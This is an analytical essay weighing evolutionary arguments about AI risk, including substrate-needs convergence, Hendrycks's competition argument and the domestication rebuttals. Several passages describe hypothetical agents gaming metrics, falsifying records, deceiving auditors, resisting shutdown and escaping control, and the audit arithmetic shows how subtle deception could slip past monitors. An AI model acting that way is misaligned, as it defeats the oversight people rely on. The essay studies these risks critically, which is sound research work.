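The model also has gaps, which the follow-up post acknowledges. It leaves out how an AI's reflection affects its motivations, though reflection could turn out to be their main cause. Motivations may also keep changing during deployment as AI systems gain better memory and more ways to communicate with one another. Culture has shaped many human motivations that selection on our ancestors' behaviour doesn't explain, and something similar could happen in AI.

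### One company at all three levels

A company might use AI agents to answer its customers' questions. The agents all use the same model, but each has its own prompt, and every prompt tells the agent to solve the customer's problem. Each month a manager ranks the prompts by tickets closed per dollar, drops the low-scoring ones and makes edited copies of the high-scoring ones. The company rents its servers and renews a server's lease only if that server was fully used.

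An analyst who looks at goals expects the agents to solve customers' problems, and to solve more of them as the underlying model improves. Based on instrumental convergence, the analyst also expects capable agents to seek whatever helps them do this, such as access to order records or more time for each ticket.

An analyst who looks at behaviour starts from the manager's ranking. Suppose careful agents close 10 tickets per dollar and solve the problem in 90 per cent of them, while hasty agents close 25 and solve the problem in 20 per cent. Careful agents solve more problems per dollar (9 against 5), but the manager doesn't measure that. If the number of copies is proportional to the score, the ratio of hasty to careful agents multiplies by 2.5 every month. Hasty agents that start as 1 per cent of the population make up half of it after five months and 99 per cent after ten. If the company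 spends the same amount on every agent, the share of closed tickets whose problem was solved drops from 88 per cent to 40 in the first five months, even though all the prompts still tell the agents to solve problems.

An analyst who looks at the servers wants to know what keeps them full. Suppose computing time is the only cost, so that a careful ticket costs 10 cents and a hasty one costs 4. If dissatisfied customers give up, switching to hasty agents cuts the load by 60 per cent, and the company lets many leases end. If they all come back until an agent solves their problem, each problem takes five hasty tickets on average (1/0.2) instead of 1.11 careful ones (1/0.9). Solving a problem then costs 20 cents instead of 11, so the load rises by 80 per cent and the company rents more servers. The load stays the same if about 79 per cent of dissatisfied customers come back each time. If more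 come back, the total bill goes up even though hasty agents look cheaper in the manager's ranking.

The servers' survival can depend on work that is of no use to anyone. A program that rereads old tickets every night would help keep a server full, and so help keep its lease. The program can last for years if its cost goes to a shared budget, but if the manager charges the agents that run it, their scores fall and the program disappears along with them.

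Some events would separate the three forecasts:

| Event | Forecast from the stated goal | Forecast from what the manager keeps | Forecast from which servers last |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer has an unusually hard problem | The agent works until it finds a solution | The agent closes the ticket quickly | None |
| The manager starts to penalise reopened tickets | No change, since the agents were already trying to solve problems | Careful agents become common again, if any are left | Fewer servers, if repeat tickets were filling them |
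| The company lets agents edit the ticket records | Honest records | None, since the manager has never selected for this | None |
| The company renews only the servers that use least electricity | No change | No change, unless the agents' costs change too | Efficient servers replace busy ones |

The third row is an example of the risk described in the behavioral selection model: hasty agents that look alike in the ranking could do very different things with the records. A fitness-seeker might mark thousands of tickets as closed, whereas a kludge might keep sending customers links to the help page. The manager can't tell from past rankings which will happen.

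### When each level is informative

A level is informative for a question only if changing something at that level, while holding the others fixed, changes the forecast. For example, if one of the Chicago drivers had a different reason for the trip, the car would still run out of petrol at the same place, so the reason doesn't help predict which cars get through. Similarly, if a hasty agent had a different motive but behaved the same way, the manager would still give it the same score, though the motive does matter once the agent can edit its own records.

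Knowing a system's goals therefore helps a forecaster when the system plans well enough to act in ways that selection hasn't tested, or to change the environment that selects it. The forecaster also needs evidence that distinguishes the system's actual goals from others that would explain its behaviour equally well. Without that evidence, the forecaster can at best predict the intermediate aims implied by instrumental convergence.

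Behaviour is informative when someone repeatedly uses the same rule to keep or drop many variants, and the situation we want to predict resembles the one where that selection happened. The forecast is weaker if competition is mild, or if the variants change the environment as they spread and the forecaster hasn't allowed for it.

Looking at physical parts helps with prediction when something other than the system's performance affects how long they stay in use, such as wear, a lease or a shortage of spares. If the company bought servers only to match the agents' workload, looking at the servers would not improve a forecast of that workload.

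A forecast that combines levels needs a mechanism that connects them. The company's rule about leases would lead agents to keep their servers busy only if the agents differed in how much they fill their servers and those on full servers were copied more. In the imaginary company, the manager copies prompts according to tickets closed per dollar and runs the copies on any server with room, so being on a full server doesn't lead to an agent being copied more.

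## The argument from physical parts and the conditions they need

In the imaginary company, selection among servers didn't change the agents' behaviour. Forrest Landry, a researcher and philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen think that selection among hardware would affect behaviour in an AI that builds all its own hardware. The AI's parts would make the next parts, so any behaviour that helped bring more parts into existence would tend to become more common. But hardware needs conditions that people can't survive. They conclude that the machines would slowly turn the Earth into a place that suits hardware and kills people, even if nobody, including the AI, wanted this. They call this substrate-needs convergence (a substrate is the physical material something is made of). Unlike instrumental convergence, it doesn't require any planning.

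### The argument step by step

Ellen gives a detailed version in *Deconfusing ‘AI’ and ‘evolution’*. It covers only fully autonomous AI, Ellen's term for an AI that keeps learning from the world and maintains and reproduces all its own hardware and code without people or other organic life. Such a system would have to run its own mines, refineries, chip factories and power stations. Ellen doesn't expect anyone to develop one in the next few years, and mentions Igor Krawczuk's argument that companies may never do so. Krawczuk thinks the supply chains would cost too much, and that human workers have advantages for a business because they adapt to surprises and can be laid off in a downturn.

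The argument runs as follows:

1. A fully autonomous AI keeps itself in existence without people.
2. Its hardware parts wear out, so the other parts have to make replacements.
3. The hardware and the code stored in it come in many variants, and some variants are better than others at maintaining and reproducing the hardware that holds them.
4. If a variant's effects on its surroundings help that hardware to last or multiply, the variant becomes more common. Over time, the parts therefore come to create the conditions they need.
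5. Those conditions lie mostly outside the range that people can survive.
6. No controller can detect, predict and correct enough of these effects to stop the process.
7. The system therefore converges on conditions that kill everyone.

Will Petillo divides the same argument into nine steps in *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped edit. Petillo claims only that the argument is plausible and does not prove the premise about control.

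Hardware certainly wears out, and an AI without human help would have to replace it. The later premises are harder to defend.

### A wide meaning of "code"

Ellen uses "code" to mean any stable arrangement of matter that has effects and can carry over into later parts, whereas programmers usually mean software. In an animal, DNA keeps its structure while most of the molecules around it react and move about, so biologists have good reason to single it out. In a machine, nearly everything keeps its structure, including the circuits on a chip and the shape of a robot's gripper. If machines also build machines, any of these arrangements could affect what the next machines are like. Ellen therefore counts them as code and calls the total across all the parts a code pool, by analogy with a gene pool.

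Hardware can pass on its features without software. A screw-cutting lathe has a long screw that guides the cutting tool, and any error in this screw's thread appears in the screws the lathe makes. If one of those becomes the guide screw of another lathe, the error passes to the next generation. A dent in the lathe's casing is just as stable, but no later lathe inherits it. So anyone who applies the argument to a feature has to show how that feature gets from old parts into new ones. In a modern factory, a part's shape comes mostly from a design file, which suggests that most inherited variation would be in software.

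### From a fitness difference to an adaptation

Ellen argues that evolution could fail to occur only if none of quadrillions of variants ever had an advantage. This argument is correct but limited. Suppose each variant independently has a one-in-a-million chance of affecting fitness. The chance that none of ten million variants affects fitness is then about 1 in 22,000, and for quadrillions it is practically zero.

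But showing that some variants are fitter is much easier than showing that the population will adapt. A commenter on Ellen's post expects selection to be so weak, and the AI so good at minimising errors, that the effect might not be measurable before the sun explodes. Population genetics gives a way to examine the first half of this objection. In a population with a constant size N, where each individual carries one copy of the code, the chance that a single new variant with advantage s eventually takes over is approximately

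(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns)).

In a population of 10,000, a new variant that makes no difference to survival has a 0.01 per cent chance of spreading to the whole population by luck. A 3 per cent advantage raises this to about 6 per cent, so even a clearly better variant usually disappears. A one-in-a-million advantage raises it only to 0.0101 per cent, and a disadvantage of the same size lowers it only to 0.0099 per cent. If 51 per cent of new variants are harmful by this tiny amount and 49 per cent are helpful by the same amount, more harmful variants than helpful ones will spread, and the population will get worse at surviving even though selection continues.

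Ellen's best reply would be that the population is enormous. Among a billion individuals, the same one-in-a-million advantage makes a variant about 2,000 times more likely to take over than it would be by luck alone. But a billion machines aren't a billion independent variants if they all come from a few design files. For features that come from those files, the relevant number is the number of competing designs, which could be small.

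Ellen also stresses that fitness depends on the surroundings, as it did in the RNA experiment. One copy of the sickle-cell gene, for instance, protects people against malaria, which is a benefit only where malaria is present. This is a fair criticism of forecasts that assume a fixed advantage. It is also a problem for substrate-needs convergence, because selection pressures that keep changing direction don't push a population steadily towards anything. The argument needs a reason why these pressures would, over centuries, add up to more hardware and a less habitable planet.

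### One AI or a population of parts

Another commenter asks how a single AI could evolve, since selection seems to require a population in which some members die or do worse than others. Ellen replies that what looks like one AI is a changing population of parts. The parts differ, hold different code and need replacing at different times.

This answer is reasonable, because the cells of one human body also form a population, and cancer develops when some of them evolve to multiply at the body's expense. Petillo makes this comparison and notes that the immune system suppresses most cells that become cancerous but misses some. So a single AI could meet Lewontin's conditions. But its parts wouldn't necessarily evolve to expand the whole system, because selection among them favours variants that increase their own share.

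Suppose an AI has 100 robots of each of two kinds. One kind spends a tenth of its time building power stations, and the extra electricity lets the factories make 50 per cent more robots of every kind. Because of the time they spend building, the builders leave 10 per cent fewer successors than they otherwise would. In the next generation there are 150 ordinary robots and 135 builders. The AI has grown from 200 robots to 285, but the builders' share has fallen from 50 per cent to 47. If this continues, the builders will become rare and the growth will stop. Biologists face the same problem in explaining any trait that benefits a whole group but leaves those who have it with fewer offspring.

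If the new electricity instead goes only to the builders' own site, there are 135 builders and 100 ordinary robots, and the builders' share rises to 57 per cent. Ellen expects useful variants to spread together in mutually helpful packages, and separate clusters of machines that keep the benefits of their own work could evolve in this way. But the clusters would have to compete with one another, and an AI that centrally plans which robots to build and where to send the electricity might allow very little competition.

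### Furnaces, servers and people

In *The convergent dynamic we missed*, Ellen illustrates the conflict with temperature. Making chips requires heating material above 1,400 °C, while computers run best when they are very cold, because cold wires have less electrical resistance. People burn at the first temperature, and below 0 °C the water in our cells freezes. (Ellen gives the higher figure for silicon dioxide, but it is closer to the melting point of pure silicon. Silicon dioxide melts at about 1,700 °C.)

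The example supports a weaker conclusion than the one Ellen draws. No single climate suits both furnaces and servers, and a planet hot enough to melt silicon would destroy every chip on it. The machines would need walls and insulation to protect them from each other, and these can protect people too. Staff already work in the same buildings as chipmakers' furnaces. In a later post, Ellen allows that mines, refineries, chip-making cleanrooms and cold server racks may be exceptions to the claim that the present world is far from ideal for machines.

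Ellen has a better argument about shared resources. When people and machines need the same atoms or energy, whatever goes to people doesn't go to the machines, and if the machines do all work better than people, they get nothing useful in return. For example, a field that grows wheat for people could hold solar panels for machines instead. But this conflict comes from scarcity and growth, not from different chemistry, since two villages can fight over the same field. Petillo explains that the different chemistry adds a danger because people who ruin their environment also harm themselves, so they have a reason to stop, whereas machines could keep running in air that nobody can breathe.

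Living things have made much of the planet poisonous to others without intending to. More than two billion years ago, photosynthetic bacteria began to fill the air with oxygen, which was toxic to many other microbes. Yet microbes that can't tolerate oxygen still live in mud and in animals' guts. This history makes it plausible that a successful new form of life could ruin the planet's surface for an older one. It doesn't show that the older one must die out, though people need more room than microbes do.

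Petillo considers the possibility that machines would stop before they used up the last habitable places, because the remaining gains would be small. Petillo replies that selection acts on every part of the AI all the time, so sceptics have to explain why any place would stay off limits. This puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Anyone who claims that the machines will certainly take everything has to show that doing so would always benefit them, even in places that take more resources to develop than they yield.

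### The limits of control

The argument depends mostly on premise 6. Ellen breaks control into five tasks: detecting what is happening, modelling it, simulating what will happen next, comparing that with what the controller wants, and correcting the difference. Each task is done imperfectly because sensors, memory and computing power are limited. If each handled 99 per cent of the harmful effects that reached it, all five together would handle about 95 per cent. But selection can act on every effect a part has, including those the controller never notices. Ellen therefore expects the harmful effects that spread to be the ones that escape correction. Adding a second controller to watch the first doesn't solve the problem, because the second would need watching too.

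How much a controller has to predict depends partly on whether chaotic effects average out, which Petillo illustrates with two examples from physics. The molecules in a gas move chaotically, but their movements average out, so the pressure is easy to calculate. When three bodies orbit one another, nothing averages out, and a tiny error in measuring their starting positions grows until the forecast is useless. If the effects of a planet-wide AI are more like the three bodies, even an extremely intelligent controller can't calculate them far ahead.

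But a controller doesn't have to predict everything in advance. Navigators can't calculate a spacecraft's path perfectly either, so they measure its position during the flight and adjust its course. People have also corrected unexpected harm on a global scale. The chemists who developed chlorofluorocarbons, once common in refrigerators and spray cans, didn't know these gases would damage the ozone layer. Scientists discovered the danger in the 1970s, and governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the gases. In the discussion of *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a commenter argues more generally that small errors don't have to build up, because people can use extra resources for backups and run a system below its limits.

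Landry answers by citing the Boeing aircraft that lost a door panel in flight, even though Boeing and its regulator had rules that should have prevented this and had already dealt with two fatal crashes. Landry thinks control fails wherever an intelligent controller forgot to check. The incident is good evidence that some errors will always get through. But the aircraft landed safely and the regulator grounded similar planes for inspection, so the incident is weak evidence that errors build up until everything fails.

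Landry also bases an argument about whether an AI is safe on a mathematical result, similar to Rice's theorem, that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it has some given property. The result is sound, but it only rules out a method that works for all programs. Engineers can still prove things about a particular program, especially if they write it with the proof in mind. Landry objects that an AI that learns is as unpredictable as an arbitrary program, but some of a program's behaviour can be guaranteed even if the rest is unpredictable. For example, a chess program might learn moves that nobody can predict, and a short piece of code could still guarantee that it never plays an illegal one.

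Ellen's stronger reason for doubt is that it is hard to say what counts as an error. The rules of chess define an illegal move exactly, but no one can write down every condition that human life depends on. Temperature is easy to measure, but Ellen thinks many other conditions are subtler. An effect bad enough to kill everyone would presumably show up at some point in crop yields or death rates, so the outcome depends on whether it shows up early enough and whether anyone still has the power to respond. General limits on prediction don't settle either question.

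The claim that an AI's complexity must outgrow its capacity for control is central to the theory, but Petillo says it rests on mathematics "beyond the scope of what I understand or can write about". When a reader asked for a link to the proof, the reply was a request that people understand the shape of the argument first. Without a proof, premise 6 raises a serious concern about large systems but does not establish a limit.

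### Whether any goal can last

Many people who work on AI safety assume that a capable AI could have almost any goal, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. Ellen answers that an AI may not keep the goal it has. A goal that leads to the AI's own destruction won't last long, and over time selection should favour whatever maintains and expands the hardware. Ellen therefore thinks a fully autonomous AI will reliably keep learning but may not keep pursuing the same goal.

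A commenter objects that this seems to prove too much, since it would make survival the only stable value that anything in the universe could have. The objection is a good one, because Ellen's example only rules out goals that conflict with survival. An AI could maintain its hardware and also protect rainforests. Ellen's argument rules out this AI only if protecting rainforests takes resources away from survival, some variants stop doing it, and those variants can spread. Whether they can spread depends again on competition inside the AI and on control.

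Human behaviour gives mixed evidence on whether goals can persist when selection works against them. One commenter on Petillo's post notes that people now have fewer children than in the last century, although evolution favours having more. But this has lasted only a few generations. Another commenter suspects, as does Ellen, that cultures devoted to reproduction would dominate human society within a few thousand generations. Such goals can evidently persist for a while, so a forecast has to estimate how long.

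The commenter who thinks that Ellen's argument proves too much also proposes a design to prevent drift. The AI would keep its goals in an unchanging core with many backup copies, and would adapt by changing only the tools that the core controls. Ellen had already addressed part of this in the post, arguing that a controller has to keep learning to keep up with what it controls, so it would become a fully autonomous AI, or part of one, and would need a controller too. An AI that stops learning altogether is by definition not fully autonomous.

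The definition doesn't show that an AI's goals must change, because a system can learn without changing every part of itself. In living things, the table that translates DNA into proteins has stayed almost the same for billions of years while the rest of the genome has evolved. Nearly every protein depends on that table, so most changes to it are disastrous. A designer could try to make the rest of an AI depend on its goals in the same way. Ellen's better reply is that code can stay the same while its effects change. A rule against polluting rivers wouldn't protect anyone from a new chemical that the AI's sensors don't detect. Fixed goals would therefore answer the claim that the goals must change, but not the worry that an AI could follow them faithfully and still do harm.

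The research organisation Forethought is much more optimistic about stability. Its *AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will make it technically feasible to build long-lived institutions that pursue many different goals, and to preserve very detailed statements of values. Forethought and Ellen could each be partly right, because preserving a statement is easier than keeping its effects the same.

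### Moving away, shutting down or changing material

Several readers accept the argument for the sake of discussion and suggest ways for a well-meaning AI to avoid the outcome, such as keeping the machines away from people, for instance on uninhabited planets. Ellen dismisses such cases as irrelevant, saying we can't soundly assume that an AI that starts on Earth would stop using Earth's resources. This is somewhat convincing as a practical warning, since the separation would have to hold for all the AI's descendants, and Petillo adds that it would take constant vigilance as well as sacrifice. But if Ellen leaves out the cases in which the machines move away, the conclusion covers only machines that stay on Earth and keep expanding there, so Ellen can't claim that extinction is certain in every case.

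The commenters' second suggestion is that the AI could shut itself down. One compares it to a villager who loves his neighbours and learns that a werewolf's bite will make him kill them at the next full moon. He would act before then, and an AI that cared about people could do the same once it understood the danger. Landry replies that the commenter has to prove that the AI cares about people and can't just assume it. This reply fails because Petillo starts his post from an AI that people have already aligned (given goals compatible with human survival) and asks whether this is enough.

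Petillo's own reply is better. An AI still in a laboratory could stop easily, but if it had already spread around the world, a shutdown would favour whichever parts were hardest to switch off, just as spraying a field favours the insects that are hardest to kill. However, the surviving insects can breed, while a surviving server can't make another server without mines, refineries and factories. If a shutdown removes 99.99 per cent of a million parts, the remaining hundred will probably wear out. The danger is greater if the survivors include a complete supply chain, or people who are willing to rebuild one. Petillo also fears that if one AI limits itself, someone else will build another that doesn't. This is reasonable, but it concerns human competition rather than the needs of hardware.

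An AI could also move to biological material. Ellen accepts that the argument would then apply only to a limited extent, or not at all, but says that the result would no longer be artificial and would lack many of the abilities that come with standardised hardware. This is a fair limit on the argument's scope, but it means the theory can't show that every kind of highly intelligent system is dangerous.

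### Upkeep without certain extinction

Some accounts of the theory present its conclusion as certain. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, the introduction to a series of posts about it, says the theory holds that no self-sufficient machine ecosystem can be compatible with biological life, even in principle. According to *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a summary of Landry's work for general readers, any attempt to use AGI will eventually end all carbon-based life on Earth.

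Ellen's own test of safety is less absolute. It requires a sound guarantee that the chance of extinction stays acceptably low over a long period, such as 500 years. Even if premise 6 were true and nobody could ever give that guarantee, it would not follow that extinction will happen. Similarly, nuclear war in the next 500 years isn't certain just because nobody can guarantee that it won't happen.

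The premises are also uncertain. If premises 2 to 6 were independent and each had a 90 per cent probability, the chance that all five were true would be 59 per cent. That would still be a very good reason not to build a fully autonomous AI. For the reasons above, however, 90 per cent looks too high for premises 4 to 6.

A forecast should include what a technology needs to keep going and how meeting those needs changes its surroundings. This modest lesson doesn't depend on a theorem about control, and the history of cars supports it. Early motorists might have said they wanted faster journeys, but cars also needed fuel, smooth roads and parking, so cities filled up with petrol stations and car parks that few drivers had set out to create. People still had to build each road and could refuse to build the next one, and some cities have since closed streets to cars. A fully autonomous AI would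 be different because it would not need people to agree to each step.

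## Finding out who or what does the selecting

Lewontin's conditions let us predict that a population will change, but not in which direction. To predict the direction, we have to find out who or what determines which variants leave successors. Suppose a kennel owner breeds from the gentlest dogs and puts down any dog that bites, while strays compete for scraps at a rubbish tip, where the dogs that give way go hungry. Both populations meet the conditions, because the dogs differ in temperament, pass some of it on to their puppies, and leave more or fewer puppies because of it. Yet over the generations we would expect the kennel's dogs to become gentler and the strays to become more aggressive.

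The same is true of AI agents. Suppose some of a company's agents break rules to get more done, and the manager makes 20 per cent more copies of them than of the others because they look more productive. If the company also catches and deletes a fraction d of the rule-breakers in each round, the ratio of rule-breakers to honest agents changes by a factor of 1.2 × (1 − d) per round. Rule-breaking spreads if d is below one in six and dies out if d is above it. When the company catches 10 per cent, rule-breakers grow from 1 per cent of the agents to half in about 60 rounds. When it has the same agents but catches 30 per cent, rule-breakers fall from half of the agents to about 1 per cent in 26 rounds.

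### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks expects competition to do most of the selecting. His argument starts with companies and armies that want to beat their rivals, and ends with people losing control:

1. AI agents become cheaper and more reliable than human workers, so an organisation that refuses to hand work over to them falls behind.
2. Users give their agents different goals and different limits, which creates variation. Companies with weaker designs copy the stronger ones, so successful designs spread.
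3. Agents with looser limits tend to do better. An agent whose instructions are "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that must never break it, even if it seldom uses them.
4. Agents also do better if they can deceive people, gain power and keep people from switching them off.
5. Meanwhile, people supervise less. After months in which the overseers have had nothing to correct, the company removes them to save money. It gives the agents access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire.
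6. AI systems begin to develop the next generation of AI systems, and people lose their influence over what the later ones are like.

Hendrycks presents this story as hypothetical and far from certain. But he thinks the general conclusion would hold even if some developers built altruistic systems, because others would build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. He accepts that natural selection sometimes produces altruism, as when animals help their relatives or trade favours. As Boudry and Friederich explain, he doubts that these exceptions would apply to AI systems far more capable than people. Trading favours, for example, works only if each side has something the other wants.

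The argument depends heavily on what "selfish" means. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, defines selfish traits as those that expand the influence of AI systems at the expense of humans. An AI that helps developers build a more intelligent but less understandable successor is selfish in this sense, whatever its motives. Boudry and Friederich use a narrower definition, in which a system that understands its own situation is selfish to the extent that its continued existence is one of its unconditional goals, regardless of what its designers want. A coding assistant without any such goal could be selfish by the first definition but not the second, so showing that AI won't acquire a survival instinct does not show that people will stay in control.

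The economist Tyler Cowen objects that the argument lacks a model. This matters most for step 3, because looser limits are an advantage only if the gains from breaking rules exceed the penalties. In the example of the rule-breaking agents, changing the detection rate was enough to reverse the result. Without estimates of such quantities, a story about how control might erode doesn't show that erosion is likely.

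### Domestication and ferality

Boudry and Friederich agree that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but object that Hendrycks shifts between two meanings of "natural selection". The minimal sense covers every population that meets the conditions, including dogs bred in a kennel, while the narrower sense covers only blind selection, in which nobody chooses with a result in mind. Hendrycks shows that AI evolves in the minimal sense, but his conclusion about selfishness relies on what we know about blind selection. He explains in an appendix that he ignores the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich reply that the difference doesn't matter for whether a population evolves, but does matter for predicting what it will evolve into.

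They propose domestication as a better comparison. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if its population was once domesticated but has regained that control. House cats are at most partly domesticated by this test, since most of them choose their own mates. With AI, people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. Even when engineers use genetic algorithms, which vary and select programs automatically, the engineers choose when to start and stop the process.

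*A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025) rejects the idea that domestication is simply human control. They say that domestic species arose from a wider range of interactions, and that no existing definition reliably separates domestic populations from others. This doesn't refute the argument about AI, which depends only on control over reproduction, whether or not that counts as domestication. But it means biology offers no sharp line at which AI would stop being domesticated.

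Domestication doesn't make a system safe either. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could completely control the reproduction of its AI systems and select them for how well they kill. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that the outcome depends on what the breeders want, and they think that most developers, customers and governments want obedient systems. They argue that even a hostile state has no use for a weapon that turns on its makers.

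The complaint about the two meanings is sound, and "AI is evolving" doesn't by itself imply "AI will become selfish". The reassuring half of the argument is weaker, because breeders don't always get what they want. Darwin described a case between deliberate breeding and natural selection, which he called unconscious selection. People keep their best animals and neglect the rest, which changes the breed even though they never planned to change it. A manager who copies whichever agents close the most tickets does the same, and much of the commercial selection of AI is probably of this kind.

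AI systems also differ from dogs in having no wild ancestors, so developers have no inherited instinct for self-preservation to breed out. Dogs got theirs from wolves, and thousands of years of breeding have not removed it. A reader of Boudry's Substack adds that even feral dogs are more likely to lick people than bite them, because they descend from animals that people shaped. An AI system that escaped would likewise keep much of what its developers had trained into it, at least for the first few generations.

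### Aircraft, reactors and cigarettes

Whether competition between companies favours dangerous products is partly a historical question. Hendrycks thinks competition has already made AI riskier, because the field has moved from programs that people could follow step by step to deep learning systems whose abilities are hard to predict. Boudry and Friederich respond with examples from two other industries.

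Flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers, as Hendrycks acknowledges. Better engineering and regulation helped, and so did passengers, who avoid airlines that seem unsafe. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 revealed serious security failures, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became one of the safest sources of energy, measured by deaths per unit of energy and even counting accidents and waste, although early critics expected operators to neglect safety in the rush to build cheap reactors.

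These cases refute the claim that competition always favours the less safe product, but the selectors in both industries were unusually well informed. Everyone hears about a plane crash, it kills the airline's own customers, and investigators can usually find the cause. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry mentions tobacco companies, which designed cigarettes to be as appealing and addictive as possible. Customers did the selecting there too, but the harm appeared decades later. Boudry attributes such harm to human intentions, such as the desire for profit, rather than to blind evolution. He is right about the cause, but a forecaster who relied on customers to reject a harmful product would still have been wrong.

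Boudry and Friederich also give two reasons AI is harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, but AI could cause harm in many unrelated ways, from helping terrorists make bioweapons to seizing computing power for itself. Engineers also understand reactors much better than they understand deep learning systems. They argue that neither difference is a reason to expect selfishness in particular. That seems right, but selfishness isn't the only danger. They mention that breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by reactivating a dormant gene. Those potatoes were dangerous even though the plant was fully domesticated and had no selfish aims.

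### Selection for usefulness

If users do the selecting, we should expect AI systems that users like. Heylighen (2026) builds a general theory on this point in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*. Living things must keep themselves alive, and natural selection has given them drives that steer them towards food and away from danger. A language model, by contrast, produces answers for others, and does nothing to restore its electricity if the supply fails. Heylighen argues that technologies spread because they are useful, so AI is under pressure to be submissive, even sycophantic, and has no reason to want to dominate anyone.

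Heylighen acknowledges that such systems can be harmful. A chatbot that always agrees will also agree with a user's delusions, and he cites reports of people who became psychotic or killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged their thinking. Selection by users won't necessarily correct this, because the people who enjoy the agreement decide which chatbot to keep.

The prediction that AI systems will be submissive is plausible for chatbots, and it fits Boudry's view that current models are obedient to the point of being annoyingly cautious. It is less convincing for agents that work unattended. An agent that restarts itself after a power cut is more useful than one that waits for a technician, so selection for usefulness can favour some of the self-maintenance that Heylighen thinks AI lacks. An agent that is useful to one user may also harm someone else, as when a company uses it to outmanoeuvre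 competitors.

The theory also has an internal difficulty. Heylighen thinks that language models absorb human values from their training text. That text records ambition and rivalry as well as kindness, so by imitating it, AI systems could acquire some of the drives that natural selection gave people, even without competing with each other. Users might suppress those drives by actively selecting against them, but they would first have to notice the drives.

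### Deception

An AI system that understands how people choose between systems might behave well only so that people keep it, in which case they would be selecting for skill at deception. Boudry and Friederich give two replies. First, a system would hide its motives in this way only if it were already somewhat selfish, so the argument risks assuming what it is meant to prove. Second, a truly Darwinian explanation requires deception to build up over many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without the developers noticing and selecting against it. Boudry and Friederich know of no good reason to expect this.

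Selection acts on variants that already exist, however they first appeared, so the charge of circularity is weak. Spraying insecticide, for example, didn't create the first insect that tolerated it. Similarly, the first slightly deceptive AI system might get that trait from its training data or a careless instruction, and selection could then act on it.

Their second reply is stronger. Boudry points out that laboratories retrain models that behave deceptively, so deception currently tends to reduce a model's fitness. But developers can remove only the deception they detect. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 models are honest, 90 are clumsy deceivers and 10 are subtle ones, and that each audit catches 90 per cent of the clumsy deceivers but only 10 per cent of the subtle ones. After three audits, about seven deceptive models remain, practically all of them subtle. The audits have cut the deceptive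 share from 10 per cent to under 1 per cent, but they would now find almost nothing, even though some deception remains. Deception could spread again only if the remaining deceptive models left more successors, on average, than the honest ones.

Boudry also doubts that current language models deceive at all. They learned from text written by people, so they write deceptive text when it suits the story, just as they write love letters in a romance. This may well explain where the behaviour comes from, but the explanation matters less once a model acts as an agent, because a false entry in a company's accounts has the same effect whether the agent was pursuing a goal or playing a part. Boudry accepts that the appearance of deception can be worrying enough.

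### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

In *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry make much the same distinction as Boudry and Friederich. Their abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, separates "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. One of their examples of an ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a computer world in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites, parasites of those parasites, and arms races evolved there, though only inside a closed system. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry disagree with Boudry and Friederich about how long the breeder scenario will last.

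Müller and colleagues argue mainly from correlated traits, which share a cause, so that selecting for one also changes the other. A cow that gives better milk is no better at opening gates, so farmers could improve the milk for centuries without losing control of the herd. AI developers select for cognitive ability, and according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the three scientists expect this to make AI systems more able, and more likely, to deceive people and escape. Boudry replies with the example of chess programs, which developers have selected for decades to play better. The programs now play far better than the best humans and are no harder to control.

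The chess example shows that skill alone doesn't produce a wish to escape. But it is a poor guide to general agents, because a chess program can act only on the board and its skill is useless elsewhere. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that such a program has no conception of what it is or how people trained it, and that developers will have strong incentives to build systems that understand both. The skills an agent needs to manage computer networks well are also the ones it would need to get past a network's defences. Müller and colleagues therefore have good grounds for their claim about the ability to escape, but an increased tendency to try needs separate evidence.

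Another dispute is about how many breeders there are. Müller and colleagues object that the domestication argument assumes central control, whereas anyone can copy and modify an open-weight model. They add that selection acts at several stages. A company may select for docility, and a platform that uses the model may then select for engagement or for evading filters. Boudry answers that selection by many breeders is still not blind. Thousands of medieval farmers and dog owners made separate choices, often without thinking about them, and produced many different breeds. He thinks this variety makes AI less likely to converge on one selfish type.

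This is a good reply to the prediction that all AI will become selfish, but Müller and colleagues don't need a prediction that strong. If thousands of people breed AI systems independently, one reckless breeder can create a dangerous lineage, and the careful ones can't prevent it. The breeders' preferences may also overlap more than Boudry assumes. Nearly all of them will like a model that is cheap to run and works on many kinds of machine, and those traits would help a copy survive outside anyone's control.

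The two sides also interpret the Darwin Gödel Machine differently. This system keeps an archive of AI coding agents, picks one, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Müller and colleagues think such methods are becoming more like an ecosystem. Boudry notes that people chose the programming problems used as tests, so people still decide what counts as success. He is right that this is breeding. But people chose only the test, not the individual agents, so they will get whatever scores well on it, including traits they never thought to measure.

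Boudry condensed his case into a commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, which PNAS published in July 2026 with a reply by the three scientists. He expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or through malice, and agrees that they would be very hard to eradicate. But he predicts an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which has lasted for decades without a catastrophe. He also argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and that well-behaved AI could hunt down the feral kind. The comparison with parasites holds only while feral AI depends on people, for example to run power stations. A parasite that kills all its hosts dies with them, but a fully autonomous AI could survive without people.

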